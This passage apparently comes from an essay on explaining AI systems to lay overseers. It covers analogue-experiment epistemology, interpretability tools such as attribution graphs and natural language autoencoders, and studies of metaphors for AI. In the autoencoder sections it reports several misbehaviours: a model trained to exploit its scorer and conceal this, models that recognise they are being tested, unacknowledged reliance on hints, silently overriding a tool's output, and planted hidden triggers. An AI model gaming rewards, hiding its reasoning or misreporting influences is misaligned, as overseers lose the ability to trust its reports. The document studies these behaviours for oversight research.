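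Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, argue that the second step assumes what the experiment was supposed to establish. Hawking's model implies that black holes radiate, but the doubt was whether the model describes real black holes, because his calculation traces the radiation back to wavelengths so short that physicists expect the known theories to fail there. Experiments on fluids can show that anything the model describes will radiate, but not that the model describes black holes.

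Together with Stephan Hartmann, Dardashti and colleagues restated the case in terms of probability in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016). Let *M* be the hypothesis that Hawking's model describes black holes, *U* the hypothesis that the effect is independent of what a system is made of, and *E* the laboratory results. The results bear on *M* only through *U*, so

P(*M* | *E*) = P(*M* | *U*) × P(*U* | *E*) + P(*M* | not *U*) × P(not *U* | *E*)

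Suppose, with invented numbers, that *M* has a probability of 0.6 if *U* is true and 0.2 if *U* is false. If the probability of *U* starts at 0.5, the probability of *M* is 0.4. Experiments that raise the probability of *U* to 0.9 raise that of *M* to 0.56. Even if they made *U* certain, the probability of *M* would be only 0.6. The paper likewise finds that a very large and diverse set of experiments would not settle the matter.

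Crowther and colleagues object to the assumption that 0.6 and 0.2 differ. If *M* had a probability of 0.4 whether or not *U* was true, no experiment on fluids would change that probability. Whether *M* and *U* are connected is the question at issue. They compare this to a dispute about consciousness between a functionalist, who thinks the right organisation is enough for a mind, and a dualist, who doubts it. Observing thousands of conscious people will not help the dualist decide whether the population of China, taken as a single system, is conscious.

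The objection may also rule out good evidence. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, recall that in 1610 Galileo inferred mountains on the Moon from markings that resembled the shadows of mountains on Earth. He had to assume, without proper confirmation, that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, yet his observations were surely some evidence. But they also doubt that finding the effect in many different fluids adds much, unless physicists have other reasons to link fluids with black holes. In their view, the support comes from specific physical similarities that experts can recognise without assuming that Hawking's model is correct. For example, the equations for the fluid also break down at very short wavelengths, because a fluid consists of atoms. If the radiation appears anyway, the corresponding breakdown in Hawking's model may threaten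 his prediction less than physicists feared. They claim only limited support, which later findings could overturn.

All of these philosophers look for an independent link between source and target, but they disagree about what can provide it. Physicists have well-tested equations for the fluid and a detailed account of where the similarity should fail. The comparison between a loan model and a bank officer has no comparable link. The trainer has only 1,000 matching decisions, and she would learn nothing about which feature the model uses by studying more bank officers.

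Another AI model might be a better source for the analogy than a person. If researchers had found that another credit model, trained by the same method on similar records, relied on postcodes, there would be good reason to suspect that the bank's model does too. Kästner and Crook similarly expect that some findings about how one language model is organised will transfer to others. The shared training method gives the comparison a causal basis that a comparison with a person lacks, although a layperson would find another model much less familiar.

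Relying on analogy is also harder to justify in the bank's case, because whoever runs the loan model can change an input and see what happens, which nobody can do with a black hole.

### Does explanation need mechanism?

Kästner and Crook want researchers to look for the mechanism in an AI system as biologists do in an organism, whereas Páez thinks that true causal explanations of black-box decisions are out of reach. They argue that most explanation methods deal with one decision or one context at a time, and that even many such explanations together do not show how the system works as a whole, which people need to know to anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

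Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers examined the network and found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

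Before that discovery, a trainer could have said that CLIP recognises objects as a person does, and its results on ordinary photographs would have supported her. She can now compare it more accurately to a warehouse worker who accepts either the sight of the goods or the label on the box as proof of what is inside. This analogy is based on a relation that researchers have found in the system, and an overseer can correctly infer from it that mislabelled objects may cause trouble. She still can't use it to predict whether CLIP will follow the picture or the label when they conflict, because the finding as described doesn't settle that.

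Anyone who had thought of sticking a label on an apple would have found this failure by testing behaviour alone, so the example does not prove that only knowledge of the mechanism can reveal it. Such knowledge helps because it suggests which of countless possible tests to run. Kästner and Crook accept that the search for mechanisms takes a lot of resources and that some contexts don't require an account of the whole system. They also reject the objection that large models are too complex for this search, arguing that researchers need to find recurring patterns, not trace every parameter. How far such research can supply the missing relations is an empirical question, but partial successes already count against the view that true accounts are impossible in principle.

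Non-expert overseers would rarely study the mechanism themselves. Kästner and Crook note that laypeople often trust technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. A passenger can accept a simple comparison for how an aircraft flies because engineers could correct it. There may be no one who understands an opaque AI system well enough to correct an analogy for it, and a fluent analogy can easily make overseers think someone does.

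### What an explainer can honestly claim

An explainer who doesn't know the internal relations can still report how outputs depend on inputs, if someone has tested this. Suppose the bank takes 200 past files, changes only the postcode and finds that the decision changes every time. When it changes only the income, the decision never changes. The trainer can now say that the model treats applicants like an insurer who sets premiums by neighbourhood. She has evidence of a causal relation between postcode and decision, although she doesn't know how the model gets from one to the other. Páez warns that generalisations from this kind of tinkering have a weak basis, so the trainer should claim the relation only for applicants like those in the files.

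Without such an experiment, she can claim only that the system's decisions match those of a cautious bank officer. She has no evidence for "It decides like a cautious bank officer", which describes how the system reaches its decisions. A longer, accurate version is "On 1,000 past applications, its decisions were those a cautious officer would have made. We do not know whether it uses income or address, because none of those applicants had a high income and a poor address, or the reverse." This helps the staff just as much with ordinary applicants, and from it they would also know to check the application of the woman who moved.

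An analogy can also describe the evidence about a system instead of the system itself. The trainer might compare the model to a medicine that researchers have tested only on adults. Good results in adults do not establish what the medicine will do in children, who may differ in ways that affect how it works. Similarly, the loan model's 1,000 good results do not establish how it will perform on applicants unlike those tested. The trainer knows both sides of this comparison because it concerns the tests, not the network.

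## Can readings of a model's internals supply the missing relations?

To base an analogy on the network itself, a trainer would need evidence about how its internal states produce its decisions. Anyone who can run a model and record its activations can look for this evidence, and researchers have built several tools to help. The best evidence comes from changing an internal state and observing what happens to the output. The tool with the most readable output describes activations in plain English, but its built-in check doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

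### Tracing an answer through the network

A single number in an activation rarely stands for a single concept, because networks tend to use the same unit for several unrelated purposes. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, therefore uses a "replacement model", which imitates parts of the original with components that are easier to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Its replacement model has 30 million components, called features. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

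An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The researchers produce it in three steps:

1. They run the prompt and add a correction wherever the replacement model departs from the original. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but their size gives an idea of how much the graph leaves out.
2. They compute how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the output.
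3. They discard weak influences and group features with related meanings by hand.

In one example, the model answered "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this one.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should not have produced that answer. The experiment resembles the bank's test of changing only the postcode on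 a loan file, except that the researchers changed a state inside the model instead of its input.

The test can refute an explanation and gives evidence about what the state does, but it has limits. Lindsey and colleagues intervene in a way that guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adds that the features they manipulate belong to the replacement model, even though the original model produces the answer.

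Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words. An asylum interview runs to thousands of words, so a caseworker could not have expected such a graph for each doubtful summary.

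### How the model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their graph shows two routes working in parallel:

| | Rough route | Exact route |
|---|---|---|
| What it uses | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| What it yields | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model then combines the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. The exact route works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also use, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

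The researchers then asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer again in this longer exchange and found the same two routes. In their view, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and separately learned to add by the two routes through training on the task itself.

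Planted-cue tests detect when a model leaves out an influence on its answer. In the addition example, the model instead described a whole procedure that the researchers found no evidence for. The graph is incomplete, so it doesn't rule out some carrying elsewhere in the network, but the two routes are enough to account for the answer.

A trainer might have told staff that the model adds like a schoolchild. The comparison fits the answer and even the model's own account, but it could mislead staff about which errors to expect. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 for this sum. If the model's rough route yielded 89 instead of 92, the model would probably get 85 too, since that is the closest number ending in 5. But the model could also be wrong by ten on 31 + 54, where a child has nothing to carry. If the rough route put that sum near 79 instead of 85, the model would get 75. Staff who expected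 a schoolchild's mistakes would not think to check such a sum.

A better source for the analogy is a shopper who estimates that two items together cost a little over 90 and knows that the total must end in 5. The central relation in this analogy, combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, matches one that researchers found in the model.

Knowledge of the mechanism also suggests where else to look for errors. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication is 36 plus 1959, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A fault in this step could therefore affect dates in a bibliography, which people would not infer from the comparison with a child doing sums.

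A layperson can use the shopper analogy without reading the graph, if someone has done the tracing. The evidence covers one model and a few kinds of problem. Another model, or the same model with longer numbers, might add differently.

### Turning activations into English

Attribution graphs need trained people to label and group the features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to obtain readable text directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training repeats the following loop:

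1. The original model reads a text, and the program records its activation *h* at one layer and one position in the text.
2. The verbalizer receives *h* and writes a description *z*.
3. The reconstructor receives only *z* and computes an activation *ĥ*.
4. The program measures the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small one.

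The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing *h̄* gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the error using the descriptions is 30% of the error from guessing *h̄*, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

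*z* can score well without being readable or true. The text is readable because both copies learn from summaries of many passages before the loop begins. Claude Opus 4.5 writes these summaries, with instructions to imagine what a language model reading the passages must be "thinking about". A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of the summaries. In early experiments without this initial training, the text in some runs became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

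### Useful descriptions with false details

A description can help the reconstructor even if its details are wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A sentence stated that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description of the activation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell, all of which are confabulations. Someone who read only the description would still correctly infer that the text was revealing a person's real name, which is a large part of what the reconstructor needs.

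In September 2026, Lek and colleagues measured how common this is. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judge descriptions in three separate roles. In the first, it answered questions about the original text or the model's behaviour using only the description. In the second, it compared each claim in the description with the original text. In the third, it counted defects in the writing. The table gives some of their results for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models.

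| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support | Share of the description taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Lek and colleagues then trained NLAs for three open-weight models by the same recipe and followed them through training. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative about the specific text, but confabulation also rose. The correlation between the FVE and an index of confabulation was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. If *R* is the share of unsupported claims, *D* the number of writing defects per description and *t* the stage of training, the index is

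*I*(*t*) = ½ [*R*(*t*)/*R*(0) + *D*(*t*)/*D*(0)]

The index therefore mixes invention with bad writing, so the correlations don't measure invention alone. Any two quantities that rise during training will also correlate, whether or not one causes the other. But the share of unsupported claims, measured separately, rose as well, which supports the basic finding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial but roughly flat rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The two teams studied different models and used different judges, so both results may be correct. Neither team found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

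A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. For example, when a model is about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", a description that mentions the planned word may be accurate even though the word hasn't yet appeared in the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured support in the text, not accuracy about the computation. The 76% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often an NLA is wrong about what a model is doing, and nobody has a comparable figure for that.

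They also tried a different reward in Flow-NLA, which adds random noise to an activation and rewards the verbalizer when its description helps to recover the original. The share of unsupported claims fell from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen and from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma, with little change in how well DeepSeek could answer questions about the text. This is a real improvement, but most claims were still unsupported.

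### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a description without invented names could be wrong about what an activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, divides descriptions into two kinds of clause. An identifying clause picks out an activation, for example by noting that it occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A characterising clause states its role, for example that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the identifying clause. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a false one that affects the reconstruction similarly, would barely change the score.

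Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that losing true claims harmed reconstruction more than losing false ones. Losing false claims related to the text also did more harm than losing unrelated ones. This suggests that the score increases with closeness to the subject, so the first result may not show that it depends on truth. All the claims they deleted were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

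The argument shows that a good score can't certify a characterising clause. It doesn't show that such clauses are usually false, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never relied on the score alone. They checked their case studies by other means:

- At the line break after "grab it", a description indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.
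- An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.
- When a rigged calculator returned 492 instead of the correct 491, the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

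In these cases the description supplied a hypothesis and a separate test supported it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts this procedure but doubts that overseers can use it where they would most want to. Its example is evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions showed signs of this awareness in 16% of cases in a test for destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it, and in less than 1% of real conversations on the company's website.

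Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect such a belief. When they made the test prompts more realistic, for instance, the signs became less frequent or stayed at the same level. This is good evidence that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But that state might represent artificial wording or a familiar question format, which the same changes would also affect.

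If a description of a model's internals doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't representing it. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed evaluation awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning. The team sampled only 50 positions in each long response, which could have missed some signs, but even descriptions of positions next to an explicit mention of the test did not reflect it.

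Anthropic warns in its announcement that the method's explanations can be wrong, and that errors about internal reasoning are harder to verify than errors about the text. Its researchers look for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and they try to confirm findings independently before fully trusting them. A reader could still easily take the explanations for confessions, because the announcement also describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text" and as literally speaking for itself.

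Their strongest evidence of practical value comes from an auditing game. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers and to conceal this. An automated auditor had to discover the motive. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for examining the internals. However, the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its verbalizer may have drawn on information already in the copy's weights as well as on the activation. That may not matter to an auditor looking for leads, but it matters to someone who wants to know what a particular activation contained.

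### States that the model can't report

A model may be unable to put some of its internal states into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied which states a model can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

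The lens relates an internal state to the words that the state tends to produce, whereas an NLA relates a state to a text from which a second model can rebuild the state. Because the lens averages over contexts, it shows a state's general tendency, and the state's effect in a particular case may differ.

Anthropic reports that Claude can use the contents of the J-space flexibly. For instance, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to retrieve France's capital, currency or continent. But the J-space plays no part in most of what Claude does, including writing grammatically and recalling simple facts. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

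The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness on which only a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed a leading version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, and that Anthropic's report changed partly in response. They were therefore outside experts, but not independent reviewers of a finished study. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open-weight model and concludes that the findings don't settle whether Claude has experiences. An overseer can use the distinction between reportable and unreportable states without settling that question.

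If much of a model's processing bypasses the states it can report, then a sincere-sounding self-explanation may omit the cause of an output because the model cannot report it. This would plausibly explain the addition example, though Gurnee's team used a different tool and the connection is a conjecture. The asylum caseworker who asks the summarising tool why it left out a date might then never get the real reason, however they phrase the question.

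An NLA might do better, because its training covers the whole activation, not just the part that the model would put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure how far this advantage extends. For example, a model with a deliberately planted hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to state the trigger, even though other tools can detect it. They don't know whether an NLA would reveal safety-relevant information stored in this way.

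A state that the model can't report may still be easy for a person to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not describe its parallel routes for addition, but researchers who had traced them could describe them in two sentences. Researchers can therefore explain the missing relations to a layperson in plain words, as long as they have tested the mechanism.

### What would a specialist have to certify?

Suppose a caseworker receives an NLA description along with a summary that omits a date. According to the description, the applicant gave an approximate date, "around March", and the model considered it too uncertain to include. The caseworker can check the transcript for what the applicant said, but she wants to know why the date was omitted, and checking that explanation would require access to the model's activations. If the summarising tool uses GPT-4o, only OpenAI and people it allows to examine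 the model would have that access.

The part she can check may also give her false confidence in the rest. If "around March" appears in the transcript, the description refers to the right passage, but it may still be wrong about why the date is missing. In the studies above, researchers and language models judged the descriptions. We don't know how laypeople would use them, and the earlier experiments with fluent explanations give little reason for optimism.

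*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes three conditions for using such text as evidence. First, specialists should test a sample of the claims about a state's role by altering the state. Second, they should present identifying and characterising clauses separately and mark untested claims about roles as hypotheses. Third, they should report how often the checkable claims are false and treat this as the minimum error rate for the claims that nobody can check. The third condition rests on a cautious but unproven assumption, since an NLA might make fewer mistakes about roles than about names and dates. How much testing is necessary depends on how much harm acting on a wrong explanation would do.

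In the caseworker's example, a specialist with access to the model could collect 200 transcripts containing an approximate date that the tool left out of its summary, weaken the state that the NLA had described, and run the tool again. Suppose the date now appears in 150 summaries, but in only 12 when she makes an equally large change to an unrelated state. She could then certify that the state often causes the tool to omit approximate dates in transcripts like these, but not that the tool "considered the date too uncertain", because she would get the same result if the state simply responded to the word "around".

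The caseworker can act on the narrower statement by searching each transcript for approximate dates. The certificate would also have to specify the model version and the kinds of transcript tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs carried over well to versions of a model with different additional training, but they did not study this carefully. So after an update, the specialist would need to repeat the experiment before the caseworker relied on the certificate again.

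## What do common comparisons for language models lead people to believe?

Few overseers will receive a tested statement about a model's internals, and those who do will read it with some comparison already in mind. They may think of the model as a search engine, an assistant or a parrot. A comparison can change which rules seem to fit an AI system, and people who choose different comparisons report different levels of trust. In experiments, however, comparisons have changed what people believe about language models more than how they use them.

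### Fifty-five comparisons and one lawsuit

The Institute for Law and AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies from debates about AI. Some describe what AI is or how it works, and others describe how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. Maas lists the issues that each one emphasises to policymakers, for example:

| Comparison | Issues it emphasises |
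|---|---|
| A product | Purchasing and product safety rules |
| A black box | Limits of explanation, loss of control, lack of accountability |
| A tool | Reliability and engineering |
| A companion | Privacy, excessive trust, deception |
| A parrot or autocomplete | Bias, mimicry, absence of true understanding |
| Nuclear weapons | Rivalry between states, proliferation |

Each comparison also leads people to overlook something. People who call a system a black box may forget that its makers chose what it should value. Treating AI as a product fits existing safety law, but that law does not address risks that arise during development.

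The comparison a judge chooses can affect whether a company is liable for what its chatbot says. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a builder has a conviction for fraud, and the builder sues the company that runs it. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that their users post. A judge who compares the chatbot to a search engine may give the company some of this protection, on the grounds that it only helped the customer find what others had written. If the judge compares the chatbot to an author instead, the company may be treated as an "information content provider", which is responsible for the false statement.

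The search engine is a good comparison if the chatbot repeated an accusation from somebody's website, because the builder can then sue whoever wrote it. If the model made up the conviction, there is no other author to sue. The judge therefore needs to know where the claim came from, which can't be learned from either comparison. Maas notes that the author comparison would make many chatbots much less profitable, given how often language models state falsehoods. Two cases before the US Supreme Court in 2023 could have clarified how Section 230 applies to algorithmic recommendations, but the Court's rulings avoided the issue.

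A comparison alone rarely determines which policy people prefer. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which people recommended responses to crime after reading a description of it as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the "virus" description put more emphasis on measures resembling public health policy, but most of them still preferred law and order.

### What people say when asked

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, recruited 12,933 people in the United States between May 2023 and August 2024 and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". After exclusions, 11,790 comparisons remained. A program grouped them by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors, including these:

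| Metaphor | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife | 10% |
| Brain | 10% |
| Search engine | 9% |
| Assistant | 8% |
| Robot | 8% |
| Computer | 7% |
| Teacher | 3% |
| Friend | 2% |
| God | 1% |
| Thief | 0.5% |

No metaphor made up much more than a tenth of the answers, so a trainer with twenty caseworkers cannot assume that they all think of AI in the same way. The question was about AI in general rather than language models, and the shares may well have changed since 2024.

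Cheng and colleagues also estimated whether each comparison treated AI as a person. Their program takes the word for AI out of the sentence and uses a language model to compute how likely different pronouns are in its place:

*A* = log [*P*(he or she) / *P*(it)]

"AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is much more probable than "it is a teacher". The share of comparisons above zero rose by 34% over the period. A measure of how warm the comparisons were rose by 41%, while a measure of how competent they made AI seem fell by 8%. These scores depend on wording, and someone who compares AI to a teacher may mean only that it explains things, so the rise does not prove that more people believed AI had a mind.

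People's metaphors were related to their trust in AI, but not strongly. Demographic differences, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6%. The results for willingness to adopt AI were similar. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

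The survey cannot show that the metaphors caused any of this, because people who already distrust AI may be more likely to call it a thief. Reported trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, for instance, two groups reported almost the same trust but used the AI's advice differently.

### When someone else supplies the comparison

In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed a different short video about language models to each of three groups of American adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computing. The machine video explained how a model produces text, the tool video explained which tasks a model suits, and the companion video presented it as a potential social partner with intentions of its own. A fourth group saw no video. The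 470 participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

| Capacities | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as knowing or remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that included holding beliefs and having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each, but its viewers still put the emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. The video's overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities it had mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not measurably change beliefs about mental capacities. The companion video did not make people more trusting. Its viewers rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among those who saw the tool video.

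In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model named Theta. One question was whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves, for instance by stating that diving was possible and then that the authorities had banned it.

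The videos again affected people's beliefs, but they made no significant difference to how much people relied on Theta overall. People chose Theta's answer 76% of the time without a video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video.

The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. Across all groups, agreement with Theta was 85% when its answer was consistent and 62% when it was not. Among those who had seen the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. This vigilance is useful, but it would not by itself have improved accuracy in this task, because contradictory answers were as likely to be correct as consistent ones. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign that an answer is wrong.

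Using the model also weakened some of the effect on beliefs. People who had seen the companion video rated the cognitive capacities at 5.41 if they had already answered the questions with Theta's help, and at 5.83 if they had not. Overseers may likewise rely less on a flattering comparison once they see the system make mistakes, provided the mistakes are as easy to spot as Theta's contradictions.

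Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of wording alone by editing articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages, and 815 of them passed a reading test. The questions covered 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

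The researchers compared the versions using Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

In the combined results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The results for language models alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on one, people's views on whether AI will match human teachers.

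A fifth group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative (Bayes factor 147,324), and they lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Reading can therefore change opinions within a single session, even though the choice between "think" and "mechanisms" did not change them.

The two experiments are compatible, because the companion video made different claims about language models, while Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of the same claims. A trainer who replaces "thinks" with "computes" may achieve little if the rest of her explanation is misleading. But the participants had probably seen human-like descriptions of AI for years, and one session cannot show the effect of that exposure. Hou and colleagues also measured opinions, not decisions about a model's output.

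Some beliefs about a model's mind may matter more for oversight than others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, while those who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to. The study did not establish that these beliefs caused the behaviour, but it suggests that an overseer who doesn't believe a chatbot has feelings may still rely too much on what she thinks it knows.

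### Four comparisons and what they miss

Cheng and colleagues suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate picture of AI than "genie" or "god". They cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who points to elevators and cameras as highly automated devices that people still control. People who think of a language model as a tool will expect bad input to produce bad output, and they will often be right. For example, misleading hints changed many answers in Young's 2026 experiment.

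She will also expect the model to pass on whatever a connected program returns, as a spreadsheet would. But the Claude model that received a wrong result from a rigged calculator reported its own answer instead, which happened to be correct. If a model silently replaced a correct figure with a wrong one, this overseer would probably miss it, because she would see no reason to check the reported figure against the calculator's log.

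Companies that sell AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, encourage people to compare the agents to human assistants or colleagues. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) quotes Google's description of agents as systems that pursue goals "on behalf of users" and show reasoning, planning and memory. An overseer who pictures a junior colleague will expect the model to defer to senior people without always admitting it. This expectation is often correct. By Young's stricter measure, models that followed a professor's supposed opinion often did not acknowledge relying on it.

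The same overseer will expect a colleague who gives a principle for one decision to apply it to the next. In the vehicle dilemma, GPT-5.2 did not apply its stated principle once the sexes were swapped. People are inconsistent too, but a manager can remind a colleague of what she said last week and expect it to make a difference. An overseer who treats the model's stated reason as its policy will not think to test it by changing one detail and running the case again.

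Murray Shanahan and colleagues propose a different comparison, in which a language model plays a role. According to Freire and colleagues, the aim is to describe human-like dialogue without attributing an inner self to the system. On this view, a chatbot that apologises is speaking in character, and what it says about itself is not a first-hand report. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers fits this view, because it gave the explanation a person would give rather than the method researchers had traced.

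Comparing a model to an actor can mislead an overseer if she concludes that the model's visible reasoning is only a performance and has no effect on the answer. Shanahan's proposal does not imply this, and some answers changed when Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with three dots, which is evidence against it. An overseer who dismissed the reasoning for this reason would not read it, and might miss the only acknowledgement that something improper had influenced the answer. In Young's study, acknowledgements of hints appeared far more often in the reasoning than in the final answers. An actor also has a life offstage, so the comparison may lead people to look for a true self behind the model's behaviour, an idea that Shanahan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

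The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues coined the term "stochastic parrot" as a warning against inferring understanding from fluent language. Bender and Alexander Koller had made a related argument with an imaginary octopus, which learns to impersonate one of two stranded people by intercepting their messages. It fails when a sensible reply depends on surroundings it has never observed. Freire and colleagues point out that this argument assumes words need a connection to the world and to speakers' intentions to have meaning. On other theories of meaning, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, which a system could learn from text alone.

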